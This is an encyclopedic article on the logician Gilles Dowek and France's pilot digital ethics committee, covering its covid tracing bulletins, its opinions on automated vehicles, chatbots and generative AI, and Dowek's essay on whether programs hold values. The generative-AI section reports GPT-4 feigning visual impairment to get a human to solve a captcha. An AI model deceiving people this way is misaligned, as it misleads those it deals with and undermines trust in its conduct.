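# Gilles Dowek and the French national digital ethics committee (CNPEN)

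## The committee and Dowek's part in its pandemic work

Gilles Dowek (1966–2025) was a French logician and computer scientist. He worked at Inria, the French national institute for research in computer science, and taught at the ENS Paris-Saclay. He founded the research team Deducteam, which develops Dedukti, a common language for writing and checking proofs from different proof systems. On his web page, Dowek listed his interests as the formalisation of mathematics, proof systems, the physics of computation, aerospace safety, and the epistemology and ethics of computing. He also consulted for a NASA-linked laboratory on a system that detects and resolves conflicts between aircraft in flight. He died on 21 July 2025.

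Dowek was one of the 27 early members of the Comité national pilote d'éthique du numérique (CNPEN), a pilot committee that the French government set up in 2019 to advise on the ethics of digital technology. The CNPEN first published several texts on the covid-19 pandemic, and later published opinions on automated vehicles, conversational agents (chatbots) and generative AI. All of these texts are collective works. Each lists the members of its working group at the back but doesn't identify who wrote which parts, so there is limited evidence of Dowek's share.

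### From CERNA to a national committee

In 2010 two French research bodies, the CNRS and Inria, each began a study of how to handle ethical questions in digital science. Both studies recommended following the model of the life sciences, for which France had had a national ethics committee since 1983. The two bodies pooled their efforts within Allistene, the alliance of French public research organisations in digital science, instead of each creating a committee. This led in 2012 to CERNA, a commission on the ethics of digital research. Max Dauchet, who chaired CERNA for six years, tells this history in CNPEN's book *Pour une éthique du numérique*, edited by Germain, Kirchner and Tessier (2022). He admits that CERNA at first had great trouble producing opinions, because its subjects were less clearly defined and had a smaller audience than they do today. Its study days were more successful,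 drawing about a thousand people over a dozen sessions.

Dowek belonged to CERNA, though his web page gives no dates. Many other CERNA members also moved on to the CNPEN.

The CNPEN grew out of the CCNE, the ethics committee for the life sciences and health. In 2018 the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani delivered a report on artificial intelligence to the government that gave ethics a large place. In September of that year the CCNE, in its opinion 129, offered to help set up a committee for digital ethics. Prime Minister Édouard Philippe took up the idea in July 2019 and asked the CCNE's president, Jean-François Delfraissy, to create a pilot committee under the CCNE's authority. It first met on 4 December 2019, with the Inria computer scientist Claude Kirchner as director. According to CNPEN's *Synthèse des contributions*, a compilation of the committee's texts up to July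 2020, the pilot committee was to report on its work in early 2021, and the CCNE would then advise on whether and how to make it permanent.

Computer scientists were the largest group among the 27 members, who also included lawyers, physicians and philosophers. The CNPEN's short biographies also list the scientific director of the carmaker Renault, a co-founder of Mozilla Europe, a member of parliament and an economist from the business school HEC.

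The government or the committee itself could start a text with a referral (*saisine*), a request for an opinion. A working group led by one or more rapporteurs then drafted the text and could bring in outsiders. According to the CNPEN, the full committee met every month to debate the drafts. For narrower subjects, it could issue a press release or a watch bulletin (*bulletin de veille*), a shorter text that raised points of concern. None of these texts was binding. The committee published some vote totals but not individual votes, so the totals do not show Dowek's position on any text.

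### Watch bulletin no. 1

The Prime Minister's first three referrals, on conversational agents, automated vehicles and AI in medical diagnosis, called for slow work, and the groups for them started in January 2020. On 19 March, in the first days of the French lockdown, the committee set up another group to monitor how the country was using digital tools during the pandemic, and on 24 March it formally referred the matter to itself. The group's first bulletin came out on 7 April. Its co-rapporteurs were Christine Froidevaux, who works on bioinformatics, and Catherine Tessier, a robotics researcher at the aerospace laboratory ONERA. Dowek is one of the 18 people listed in the group. Sixteen of them were committee members, more than half of the committee, so his presence does not by itself suggest a special role.

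Half of the bulletin concerns what the committee called fraternity, meaning help for carers, isolated people and people in poverty, much of it organised online. The committee recommended that telephone operators lift the caps on cheap subscriptions during a crisis, that public services continue to let callers speak to a person, and that platforms delete the data of volunteers and the people they helped once the crisis was over. It also recommended that care homes appoint someone to mediate video calls between residents and their families, because first seeing a dying patient on a screen can harm relatives.

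The other half, which stayed relevant longer, concerns the digital tracking of people. The committee distinguished collective tracking, which follows groups to model the epidemic or find clusters, from individual tracking, which follows named or identifiable persons to warn contacts or enforce the lockdown. It listed ten possible sources of data, including telephone location, proximity records from an app, and video surveillance with or without face recognition, as well as less obvious ones such as bank card payments, household electricity consumption and connected thermometers. The committee considered even aggregated data a risk, since a map of where a group lives can still lead to discrimination against it.

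The committee wrote that any measure had to respect necessity, proportionality, transparency and fairness. It then went through the ways a tracking system could fail to do so.

The first difficulty was compulsion. A government could cite the urgency of the situation and the need to reach many people to justify compulsory tracking, but people who object may switch off their phones when they go out, which defeats the measure. Voluntary tracking avoids this problem, but a choice that is voluntary in law may still not be free. The committee named nudging, social pressure and imitation of friends and relatives as threats to free choice. It also noted that a person who consents exposes their contacts without those contacts' consent, and that a voluntary scheme can shift responsibility for the epidemic from the community to the individual. For the scheme to be fair, the state would have to supply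 devices to people who wanted to join but did not own one. The committee recommended guaranteeing free and informed consent.

The committee was at least as worried about how long the measures would last. Exceptional measures have often outlasted the emergency that justified them and become part of ordinary law. In its bulletin, the committee therefore asked for a strict legal time limit, announced in advance, with no automatic renewal. It also said that individual tracking should switch off automatically when the legal period expires, and that the authorities should account for this publicly.

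The committee noted that any such system will produce false positives and false negatives, however good its encryption and cross-checks. It said people should be able to report an error, receive an answer and seek redress for harm, and that those who had joined voluntarily should be able to leave and have their data deleted. It also saw a risk that people would be stigmatised because an app had flagged them as possible carriers or because they had declined to use it, and that police, employers or insurers would put the data to other uses. To limit these risks, the committee recommended collecting the minimum of data, storing it locally where possible, publishing information about the code, and having public authorities certify and audit the apps. It saw no need to change the law quickly, since European data protection rules already provided for exceptions in a crisis and a hasty reform could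 do lasting damage.

The bulletin is weakest on proportionality. The committee asked the authorities to define criteria of effectiveness and to reassess necessity and proportionality at regular intervals, but it proposed no criteria. It did not say how many infections an app would have to prevent to justify the data it collected, or what result should lead the government to withdraw it. In early April 2020 nobody had the evidence to set such thresholds with any confidence. Still, a government could follow nearly all of the bulletin's recommendations and run an app that prevented very few infections.

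### The contact-tracing opinion

Three weeks later the committee's tone had changed. In a press release of 29 April it warned that several tracing apps might soon be on offer to French users and that, if the state approved none of them, people would adopt whatever was available, without ethical guarantees or democratic control. Without waiting for its own full analysis, it therefore stressed the importance of an app under the sovereign control of French or European citizens, subject to an independent judgement of its ethical qualities. The committee was now comparing a public app with private ones rather than with no tracking at all. Its argument depends on the prediction that many people would install the private apps, for which it gave no evidence in the press release.

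The next day the health minister, Olivier Véran, and the secretary of state for digital affairs, Cédric O, asked the committee for an opinion on digital tools for leaving lockdown. The committee answered on 14 May. Dowek is also listed in this working group, along with 22 others, and all but two of the 23 were committee members. Froidevaux and Tessier were again co-rapporteurs. Among others, the group heard Bruno Sportisse, the head of Inria, which employed Dowek and was involved in StopCovid, the government's planned app.

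The opinion deals with three systems. SI-DEP collected the results of virus tests, and Contact Covid was a database in which health teams recorded patients and the people they had met. StopCovid was to use Bluetooth to detect when two phones had been close together. Bluetooth cannot detect a wall between two people or a doctor's protective equipment, so some alerts would be false.

A short annex explains the choice of method through a story in which Alice meets Bob, turns out to be ill three days later, and needs a way to warn him.

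- She can write his telephone number in a notebook. Bob may not want to give it, and then he gets no warning. Contact Covid rests on this principle, with a professional investigator asking for the names.
- They can go by pseudonyms, Xlthlx for Alice and Qfwfq for Bob. A third person, Zoé, receives the information that Xlthlx and Qfwfq have met. When Alice falls ill she tells Zoé, and Bob asks Zoé every day whether Qfwfq has met anyone infected. This is the "centralised" method, which StopCovid used under the name ROBERT.
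- Bob can keep the pseudonym Xlthlx in his own telephone. When Alice falls ill, she announces to every telephone in the system that Xlthlx is ill, and Bob recognises the name. This is the "decentralised" method, DP3T, which Germany and Switzerland were about to adopt.

In the centralised version, Zoé holds every pair of pseudonyms for the country, but only she and Alice know that Xlthlx is ill. The decentralised version has no Zoé, but it sends the information that Xlthlx is ill to every telephone. The committee endorsed neither version and remarked that the words "centralised" and "decentralised" carry implicit meanings that can obscure how the systems work. It also mentioned a third design, still in development, which attaches an identifier to each meeting instead of each telephone.

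According to a footnote, the annex comes from an article due to appear in the magazine *Pour la Science* in July 2020. The footnote does not include the author's name. Dowek wrote a monthly column for the magazine from May 2014 to June 2021, so the article may well be his, but this is a guess.

In its opinion, the committee compared the app with human tracers. It observed that people tend to fear what a machine does and to prefer a human doing the same job, even when the human intrudes more. A database run by human operators can leak at least as much as an app's records. Human tracing also depends on telephone calls that people may not answer and on memories that may be wrong, and anyone can declare false contacts. But the anonymity that protects the app's users also prevents a health worker from contacting and supporting someone who has received an alert, at least until that person comes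 forward. The committee thought the two approaches could complement each other, but it saw two major risks in combining them. Linking an anonymous database to a named one can destroy the anonymity of the first. And if the app escaped the control of the national authorities, the state could also lose its sovereign control of SI-DEP and Contact Covid.

The opinion is firmer on consent than the bulletin is. The committee considered voluntary use indispensable, even though it accepted that this could make the app less effective. It ruled out rewards for users and insisted that no one should need the app to obtain care or a job. It also called for published source code, trials on a small sample before general release, an independent evaluation of effectiveness, and a single monitoring committee that included members of parliament and civil society.

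The government launched StopCovid on 2 June, less than three weeks after the opinion, which left little time for trials. According to a text on the government's information site Vie publique, written as infections rose again that autumn, the app was by then sending as many alerts each day as it had sent in total from 2 June to 31 July. The number of users had hardly changed. The text presented this as a sign that the app had become useful, but the comparison also means that the app had warned very few people in its first two months.

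### The later bulletins and Dowek's own texts

Dowek was not in the working groups for the two other pandemic bulletins, both dated 21 July 2020. The first was on disinformation. Platforms had cut back human moderation during the lockdown, partly because moderators could not safely handle illegal content from home, and the CNPEN asked for a quick return to human supervision. It also argued that the state alone should not control what platforms remove or promote. The full committee approved this bulletin on 8 July by 16 votes to 1, with 2 abstentions. The committee wrote the second bulletin, on telemedicine, with members of the CCNE. Remote consultations and care had risen from 10,000 to nearly a million a week within three weeks. This bulletin also passed on 8 July, with 14 votes in favour and 2 abstentions.

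Dowek also wrote about the pandemic under his own name, and his list of publications, *Philosophy of sciences papers*, contains two essays on it. "Les réseaux condition nécessaire du confinement et nouvel outil de santé publique" ("Networks, a necessary condition of lockdown and a new tool of public health") appeared in *Pandémie 2020*, a collection edited by Emmanuel Hirsch, a fellow member of the CNPEN. "Éthique et informatique : les leçons d'une pandémie" ("Ethics and computing: the lessons of a pandemic") followed in the journal *Polethis* in 2021.

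In 2021 he was also listed as a speaker on the distance-teaching panel of a conference on digital technology and the pandemic (CNPEN, 2021). Froidevaux chaired the panel, which also included a student and representatives of the Versailles education authority and the CNED, the French public distance-learning body. The subject suited Dowek, who had pressed the administration since 2005 to bring computer science into schools and had sat on the committee that proposed the senior high school curriculum of 2011.

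The pilot phase continued for years after the review planned for early 2021. In a manifesto printed in Germain and colleagues' 2022 book, the members called the creation of a permanent, independent committee urgent. Dowek's web page, which listed a prize from 2024, still described his CNPEN membership in the present tense. The members of the permanent body, the Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique (CCNEN), were appointed in September 2025, two months after his death.

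## The opinions on automated vehicles, conversational agents and generative AI

Dowek is listed as a member of the full committee, which adopted the opinions on automated vehicles (no. 2), conversational agents (no. 3) and generative AI (no. 7), but not among the working-group members or other contributors named in them. The members present adopted opinions 2 and 3 unanimously, so Dowek voted for them if he attended, but neither text lists who did. The committee did not report a vote for opinion 7.

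### Automated vehicles

In his 2019 referral on the "autonomous vehicle", the Prime Minister asked the committee to coordinate with Anne-Marie Idrac, who was leading the national strategy for automated road transport. The rapporteurs were Raja Chatila, a roboticist at Sorbonne University, and Catherine Tessier, who had also co-led the pandemic work. Their group heard carmakers, a shuttle maker, a train maker, transport operators, and officials from the transport ministry, Lyon and Rouen. The list of those heard includes no drivers' union or road victims' association. CNPEN adopted the resulting opinion, *Le « véhicule autonome »* (2021), on 7 April and published it on 20 May. Chatila and Tessier presented it in public that December. *Conference Autonomous vehicles* (2021), the event page of the VP-IP Chair, a research chair on personal information at the Institut Mines-Télécom, lists the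 same working group as the opinion, and neither list includes Dowek.

The committee began by objecting to the word "autonomous". Robotics engineers call a machine autonomous if, once programmed, it carries out its tasks without human intervention, whereas a person's autonomy is the ability to set goals and choose actions freely. The committee thought that people who hear a car called autonomous would confuse the two meanings. They might then fear an unpredictable machine, believe that the car "chooses" which pedestrian to hit, or suppose that they have no responsibility for the journey. The committee therefore asked the government to write "véhicule à conduite automatisée" (automated driving vehicle) in its regulations. It also rejected "délégation de conduite" (delegation of driving), because people delegate to other people, who take on part of the responsibility.

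The government did not follow this advice. On 14 April 2021, a week after the committee adopted the opinion, the government issued an ordinance on criminal liability for the "véhicule à délégation de conduite". The committee had cited no evidence that the name changes how people drive or whom they blame, which may have made the recommendation easy to ignore.

The committee then examined the benefits that supporters of automated driving expect, including fewer deaths because automation would remove drunk, speeding and sleepy drivers. But road deaths vary across the world and seem to follow economic development, whereas companies were planning automated vehicles mainly for industrialised countries and for places with few accidents, such as reserved zones and low-speed areas, where they would replace few dangerous journeys. The committee therefore asked manufacturers to measure the effect on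 safety through realistic simulations and trials at a representative scale in several environments.

According to the CNPEN, automated driving functions were neither operational nor on sale in 2021, with very rare exceptions. By 2025 the American company Waymo was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in several cities, including Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Trials at the scale the committee wanted are therefore possible, although crash rates in Phoenix would not necessarily apply to French roads.

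The committee was also cautious about the promise of mobility for people who cannot drive. Many elderly or disabled passengers need someone to help them into the vehicle, so it recommended providing human helpers. Automated vehicles also work best on roads with connected signs and communication equipment, and must otherwise rely on their own sensors. Remote areas, where the need is greatest, could therefore get poorer service than elsewhere, and the committee asked for a national plan to distribute the infrastructure fairly.

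The committee cited estimates that an automated vehicle's sensors and computers raise its energy consumption by 3 to 20%, while smoother driving, convoys and better management of junctions could save 9% on average. These figures leave out the energy used by communication networks. Owners might also send empty cars around the streets if driving cost less than parking. The committee saw a clearer gain in lorry convoys on motorways, where the following lorries meet less air resistance. It recommended an environmental approval process that covers the infrastructure as well as the vehicle. It did not dispute the technology's economic importance to the car industry, but warned that this must not lead to lax approval, and asked the authorities to assess the effect on jobs sector by sector.

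The best-known moral question about these vehicles is whom the car should hit when it cannot avoid a crash. The committee treated this as a thought experiment about human choices, which leaves out the sensor errors and short reaction times of a real crash. The options it set out included banning automated vehicles from some areas, giving them separate lanes, and programming the software to pick at random, follow explicit rules written into law, or treat such situations like any other. In the original edition, the CNPEN said it had discussed the question but made no recommendation. A German government committee had gone further in 2017 and ruled out any distinction between potential victims. The French committee accepted that someone must decide in advance how the software classifies what it detects and how it selects an action. Without a recommendation, that decision stays with the manufacturers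 until a legislator intervenes.

The opinion on automated vehicles was more definite that the vehicle is not a moral agent and that people are responsible. Its legal annex explains how the April 2021 ordinance divides criminal liability. While the automated system is on and working within its conditions of use, the manufacturer is presumed responsible but can rebut the presumption. The driver becomes responsible after choosing to take back control, failing to take over by the end of a transition period, or disobeying the police. Civil compensation was less settled, but the annex suggests that the owner's insurer would probably pay the victim first and then claim against whichever company it held responsible.

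For shared vehicles, the committee wanted a remote operator to be able to take control at any time, "within the limits of feasibility". That qualification is important because, as the committee noted, one operator might supervise several vehicles, lose attention during long quiet periods, and then face several incidents at once. Air traffic controllers also handle many vehicles, but situations on the road usually develop faster.

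Its recommendations on personal freedom deal with data and control of the car. Automated vehicles record their passengers, pedestrians and nearby homes, and the committee feared a gradual slide into general and permanent surveillance. It asked that only the public authorities be able to lock or move a car against its user's wishes, and only for specified purposes within a precise legal framework. It also wanted every private vehicle to keep a manual mode. That recommendation could become hard to defend if automated driving proves much safer, because people who chose to drive manually would then put other road users at greater risk. The committee did not discuss that case, but it asked for citizens' consultations before any area admits automated vehicles, which would give those other road users a say.

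### Conversational agents

Opinion no. 3 answered another of the Prime Minister's 2019 referrals. Its rapporteurs were Laurence Devillers, with whom Dowek also wrote a play, and Alexei Grinbaum. The committee adopted CNPEN's *Ethical issues of conversational agents* (2021) on 15 September and published it on 9 November with a press release, CNPEN's *Agents conversationnels* (2021). Most chatbots still followed scripts then, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the committee already gave much of its attention to large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3.

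The working group consulted the public in 2020 with a questionnaire on twenty topics, many with a short scenario. In one, a user asks for a pizza and the chatbot offers only one of the fifteen pizzerias in the neighbourhood, perhaps because of a commercial agreement. The CNPEN reported around 100 respondents from June to October, but according to *Conversational agents*, an overview on the AI-Regulation website, the consultation received 96 contributions between July 2020 and January 2021. The group held three working sessions on the answers and chose not to analyse them quantitatively. It reported that opinions were strongly polarised. Some respondents treated the chatbot almost as a person and others as a harmless tool, but readers cannot tell how many held each view.

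Respondents disagreed, for instance, about insulting chatbots. Some saw nothing immoral in it, because a program has no feelings. Others thought that the habit degrades the user and could carry over to conversations with people. The committee leaned towards the second view, reasoning that people cannot strip language of its social meaning just because they are talking to a machine. It recommended only that manufacturers plan for insults and that the chatbot neither insult the user back nor report the user to an authority.

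This reasoning rests on the committee's main claim, that people spontaneously attribute thought, will and feelings to anything that talks to them. They did so in 1966 with ELIZA, a program that played a psychotherapist by turning the user's own phrases into questions. A warning that the speaker is a machine weakens the effect without removing it, and some users become emotionally involved even though they know this. The committee did not want to suppress the effect everywhere, since it can help in medical care, for example, but it held that no user should come to see a chatbot as a responsible person. It recommended that manufacturers limit the human features of their chatbots, and that anyone talking to one be told clearly that it is a machine.

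The duty to inform has since become European law. In 2021 France had no such rule, while California had required since 2019 that bots used to sell products or win votes be disclosed as bots. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, obliges providers to ensure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. It has no equivalent of the broader recommendation to limit human features.

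On manipulation, the committee discussed a chatbot that blocks a fast-food order because its user has not exercised enough. The designer can have it lie, for example by saying that the restaurant has run out, or give the true reason with medical advice. The committee accepted that nudging (influencing people without restricting their options) is not always wrong, but it considered hidden deception an attack on the user's autonomy even when the purpose is good. It said that a manufacturer that builds in the capacity to influence behaviour should tell users and obtain their consent, which they can withdraw at any time.

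Manipulation can also arise without anyone planning it. Developers often measure a chatbot's success by how long people keep talking to it, and some train the system to maximise that time. If users tend to answer insults, such training could produce a chatbot that insults them. Consent does little against such influence, because the manufacturer may not know about it. The committee's own reasoning raises another difficulty. If telling people that a chatbot is a machine does not stop them from responding to it as a person, warning them that it may influence them may not protect them much either.

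Since 2 February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that use subliminal or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The committee went further and recommended consent for any deliberate influence, including ordinary nudges that would usually fall below the Act's threshold of harm.

### The deadbot

A deadbot is a chatbot that imitates the way a dead person spoke or wrote. The committee's main example is a young Canadian man who used GPT-3 to talk with an imitation of his dead girlfriend. He supplied samples of her conversations, and the model produced new replies in her style. He later said the chatbot seemed to perceive emotions and to find the right words at the right time. OpenAI restricted the access of the Californian programmer whose service he had used.

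Consent is already a problem at the first step, collecting the dead person's messages. French law allows people to leave instructions about their personal data after death, but its drafters did not have imitation in mind. If the woman had left no instructions, the CNPEN found it problematic to ask her heirs for consent, because the law does not allow personal data to pass from one person to another. Even if she had consented while alive, she could not withdraw her consent after death. Without a specific law, the decision is left to the user.

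Photographs and recordings preserve what a person did or said, whereas a deadbot generates sentences that the person never said and, at most, could have said. These sentences still affect the listener as if they were the person's own, and the committee regarded responsibility for them as a new legal and ethical question. A Japanese project of 2018 avoided this question by using a robot that wore a printed mask of the dead person's face but used only speech and gestures recorded while the person was alive.

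The Canadian knew that he was talking to a machine, as most users of deadbots would, but a user may set that knowledge aside to feel the dead person's presence. After a run of familiar sentences, the model may then produce one that is offensive or completely out of character. The committee expected this to be painful for the user, who has to wonder whether the sentence was an error or meant something. It also worried about the effect on mourning, though it cited no study of mourners who had used such a system. The Japanese robot was designed to work for only 49 days, the traditional mourning period, but nothing in the Canadian case set a comparable limit.

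The committee recommended that Parliament legislate on deadbots, but only after a broad public debate. Parliament could decide to forbid them. In case Parliament allowed them, the committee also recommended rules on the dead person's consent, the collection and reuse of data, the operating time, the vocabulary, the chatbot's name and the conditions of use. It did not say how long a deadbot should run or whether an heir's consent should ever be enough.

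Respondents to the consultation were also divided over deadbots, which imitate dead people. Some were fascinated by a way to "cheat" death, and others considered any such imitation an attack on human dignity. The committee admitted that dignity is hard to define. In a footnote, it cited a 1995 decision in which France's highest administrative court let a town ban "dwarf-tossing" even though the man whom spectators threw had consented and was paid. If a court reasoned the same way about deadbots, the dead person's prior consent would not be enough to rule out a ban.

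The AI Act has no rule specific to deadbots. It requires users to be told that a chatbot is a machine, but this would have changed nothing for the Canadian, who knew it from the start.

### Generative AI

The third opinion came much faster. Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister for digital affairs, sent his referral on 20 February 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT. The committee adopted CNPEN's *Ethical issues of generative artificial intelligence systems* (2023) on 30 June. CNPEN's *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative* (2023), the press release of 5 July, presents the text as a continuation of the chatbot opinion. Chatila, Devillers and Grinbaum were the rapporteurs. The working group heard public officials, two people from Google and a co-founder of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. It heard nobody from OpenAI, although much of the text concerns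 OpenAI's products.

A language model computes correlations between tokens (fragments of text) and continues a text with likely ones. The committee argued that it therefore has no access to what the words mean to people and can mix true and false statements in the same fluent style. Readers give the text its meaning and often trust it. The committee extended its concern about vocabulary to these systems. OpenAI had reported a test in which GPT-4 pretended to be visually impaired so that a person would solve a captcha for it, and the committee described this as creating the "illusion" of lying. This wording avoids morally blaming the machine, but it does little to help the person who was misled, and the behaviour matters for safety whatever it is called.

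The committee did take the behaviour seriously in its ten recommendations to designers. Designers of a foundation model (a large model on which others build applications) should study its unexpected behaviour before release, possibly with an independent team that attacks the system, and publish the results on the day of release. They should do the same with standardised tests for bias. They should also prefer training sources whose quality they have checked against explicit criteria. But the committee also advised designers not to "over-police" their models and to alter the generated language no more than proven risks require, without saying who decides when a risk is proven.

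The most far-reaching of the twelve recommendations on governance was to treat generative systems and marketed foundation models as high-risk under the AI Act, which was still being negotiated. Non-commercial open-source releases would face lighter transparency and evaluation requirements. Both the provider of a model and the company deploying an application built on it would be legally responsible. The committee also asked for a public research centre on AI and society, studies of the effects on pupils before schools adopt these tools, and a standard measure of environmental impact.

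The final Act created separate duties for providers of "general-purpose AI models" rather than placing all these systems in the high-risk class. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. High-risk status still depends mainly on how a system is used, for example in recruitment. The committee's view of responsibility was better received in France. The CNRS Ethics Committee (2024) wrote that texts by the CNPEN, CERNA and others usefully clarify the issues that chatbots raise, and noted their insistence on legal and moral responsibility. This judgement is not fully independent, because the CNRS had helped to create CERNA.

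The committee considered it essential to distinguish machine-generated text from human text, because only a human author can answer for a text and because the source of a fraudulent text must be traceable. It asked designers to add watermarks and the state to make them compulsory. Of the committee's recommendations, this one has the clearest counterpart in law. Grinbaum had already argued for it in a 2022 article with Laurynas Adomaitis, which the opinion cites.

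A language model usually has several plausible choices for the next token, and software can watermark its text by favouring some of them according to a fixed pattern. Readers do not notice the pattern, but a program that knows it can count how often the favoured tokens occur. A high count is strong evidence of a watermark in a long text, though it may be due to chance in a short message. The committee wanted watermarks that resist erasure and that checking software can detect whichever company's model wrote the text. It acknowledged that these two aims are hard to reconcile and that no watermark is certain to work.

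The committee still called watermarks a necessary step, and this seems right for large commercial services, where most users will not bother to remove them. The case is weaker for open models, which the committee also wanted to encourage, because anyone running one can switch the watermark off. A text without a watermark may therefore still be machine-written, which limits how teachers could use the detection tools that the committee wanted the authorities to give them.

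Article 50 of the AI Act now requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, which includes both of the committee's criteria. This requirement was also originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027.

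## Can a program have values? Dowek's essay and public talks

The collective opinions reveal little about Dowek's own views, but he signed a chapter in the committee's 2022 book, "Un objet informatique a-t-il une éthique propre ?" ("Does a computing object have an ethics of its own?"). He omitted "propre" from the title in his own list, *Philosophy of sciences papers*. The book contains fourteen individual contributions, including this one, and five texts from the committee's referrals.

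### Whose values are in a program?

Germain and colleagues, the book's editors, write in their introduction that Dowek stresses in his chapter that digital ethics is particularly complex because it has to study tensions between the moral values of human beings and those in a programmed object. A hospital ethics committee, by contrast, mostly deals with conflicts among people, for example between a patient who refuses a transfusion and a doctor who wants to give it.

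He divided the chapter into six parts, which run from ethics and grammar through new questions, dilemmas and values to "a new complexity". The fourth is headed "Être est paraître" ("to be is to appear"). The usual French phrase is "être et paraître" ("being and appearing"), so this is either a pun or a misprint. The difference matters because someone who thinks that to be is to appear would accept that a program has values if it behaves as though it does. In the fifth part, he asks whether the values are the program's or the developer's.

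Some programs clearly have no values of their own. Dowek's *Explanation* (2023) gives the example of a bank that lets a computer approve or refuse loans. If the bank tells its programmers that a bad loan is ten times worse than a wrongly refused customer, the program will refuse many people who would have repaid. The program applies the bank's ranking of harms, but it doesn't hold those values any more than a sheet of paper with the same rule written on it would.

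Machine learning makes the answer less clear. In the same book, Max Dauchet describes deep learning as the automatic adjustment of millions of parameters, which sometimes works surprisingly well although nobody knows how to interpret them. A loan program built this way might mark down applicants from certain districts even though neither the bank nor the programmers chose this. Similarly, the committee gives the example of a chatbot that learns to insult people because insults prolong the conversation. It would be odd to call these the developer's values, since they might appall the developer. Calling them the program's values at least makes it clear that we should look for them in the program. But people are still responsible for the result, because the developer chose the training method and the bank chose to use the program.

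Dowek had already raised the question on 25 September 2020, in a one-hour talk at an event on machine learning for computing professionals. In the abstract for *Machine learning et éthique*, Dowek (2020) wrote that computing raises ethical questions very different from those that medicine and the life sciences have raised since Hippocrates. He thought that traditional values such as privacy, transparency and intelligibility needed rethinking, and he saw a new question emerging: whether a non-human being such as an algorithm or a robot can have values. Most unexpectedly, in his view, people had to ask again what makes human beings unique, a question they thought they had settled.

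Some of Dowek's colleagues saw more continuity with medicine than he did. In the 2022 book, Raja Chatila examines the principles in European texts on AI and describes digital ethics as strongly inspired by bioethics, though distinct from it. Christine Froidevaux and Gilles Adda compare the two fields and find that they proceed similarly.

On 14 April 2022, two months after the book came out, Dowek returned to the question in English at a seminar linked to Frama-C, a set of tools for analysing programs written in C. In the abstract for *Ethical challenges for artificial intelligence*, Dowek (2022) asked what makes human beings so singular if a program can have values. He did not answer this in either abstract. Even if people share values with programs, they may still be singular in other ways, for instance because they can suffer or because they answer for what they do. Dowek also wrote in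 the 2022 abstract that a program's decisions must be intelligible to the people involved if they are to be accountable. "They" most naturally means the people, which would leave responsibility with them whether or not programs can have values.

### Tessier's caution about words

Catherine Tessier's chapter comes straight after Dowek's, and she is much more wary of this kind of language. According to the introduction, which she wrote with Éric Germain and Claude Kirchner, she urges readers to resist shifts in vocabulary that lead to excessive and often unfounded demands and promises. In her headings, she puts "autonomous", "artificial intelligence", "human control" and "ethics" in quotation marks. She had also been a rapporteur of the opinion that asked the government to stop calling vehicles autonomous.

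The editors, Germain and colleagues, warn that people sometimes call digital systems autonomous or intelligent, or even credit them with their own "ethics", and that this vocabulary can cause confusion with living things. Dowek asks in his title whether a computing object has an ethics of its own. He only posed the question, so the warning does not necessarily apply to him, but it would apply to anyone who simply answered yes.

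The two positions are compatible if a program's values are just the priorities it puts into effect. Tessier could agree that a loan program favours some people over others and that someone should examine it. The tension Dowek described would then be a mismatch between what people care about and what the software does. The editors' wording allows this reading, because they write of values that "se retrouvent" in a programmed object, which can mean that the values ended up there, perhaps because people put them there.

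The disagreement is real if a program can have values in the way a person does, because "autonomous" or "ethical" could then sometimes accurately describe a machine, and a general warning against such words would be a mistake. Neither the editors' summary nor the two abstracts show that Dowek held this view, and he belonged to the committee that denied that an automated vehicle is a moral agent. Colleagues may also have read the chapter as putting people first. The Société informatique de France, the French learned society for computing, cites the chapter in its obituary, *Le temps d'un au revoir*, when it credits Dowek with an ethical demand that computing serve people instead of enslaving them.

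Both ways of speaking can mislead. If a bank says that its program has values, a customer who was refused a loan may conclude that nobody at the bank is to blame. If the bank says that the program is only a tool, the customer may take the refusal for a neutral calculation and never ask what the program favours. Tessier's advice helps with the first problem, and Dowek's question helps with the second. In most cases it is probably clearest to say what the program's priority is and who set it, or to admit that nobody did.

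Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, another contributor to the book, looks for the hard questions at the boundary between people and machines. Ganascia (2021) separates commands that people give deliberately, by speech or gesture, from those that a machine detects from their emotions, posture or brain activity. For deliberate commands, he wants to ensure that the machine does what the person meant. One can check this without deciding whether the machine has values.

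### Asking what a thing is before whether it is good

In 2023 Dowek spoke on how AI can change the world at the Rencontres philosophiques Michel Serres. The Société informatique de France quoted a few sentences of the talk in its obituary of him. Dowek told the audience that he was trying to understand the world they live in, not especially to reassure them. He thought this was impossible for anyone who starts by asking whether something is good or bad. In his view, people should first ask what it is, how it works and where it comes from, and then ask the moral question.

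This seems to reverse what he had said six years earlier. On 23 May 2017, when he was a member of CERNA, he spoke at a public session of the French Academy of Sciences. According to the programme, *Les enjeux scientifiques de l'éthique du numérique* (Académie des sciences, 2017), he set out to show that ethical questions are a fertile source of scientific ones, as questions about computer security had been before. Concern for privacy had led to research on making data anonymous, and plans for electronic voting had led researchers to design voting protocols and study their limits. He expected the same to happen with the need to justify decisions and with fairness, for which he cited the algorithm that then allocated places in French higher education. In these examples, the moral concern comes before the technical understanding. The two positions are compatible if a moral concern may prompt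 research but the verdict has to wait for the results.

The committee did not always follow Dowek's order when it had to advise quickly. Germain and colleagues recall that from the spring of 2020 many subjects it had expected to study at leisure became urgent, and that it tried to reconcile speed with scientific rigour. The contact-tracing opinion took two weeks but still followed the order in its annex on how the methods work. The earlier press release in favour of a sovereign app did not, because the committee issued it before finishing its analysis.

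Some judgements also need very little technical knowledge. The committee could insist, without knowing which protocol the app would use, that nobody should need the app to obtain medical care. For other questions, it recommended precautions suited to incomplete knowledge, such as a legal time limit and regular reassessment. Dowek's order is therefore hard to apply strictly to urgent advice, but it helps in deciding which parts of the advice should be provisional.

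Another weakness of requiring people to understand a system before judging it is that a company can put off criticism by keeping the system secret. The committee asks designers to study their generative models before release and publish the results. This is a reasonable answer because it makes the people who know most about a system responsible for explaining it.

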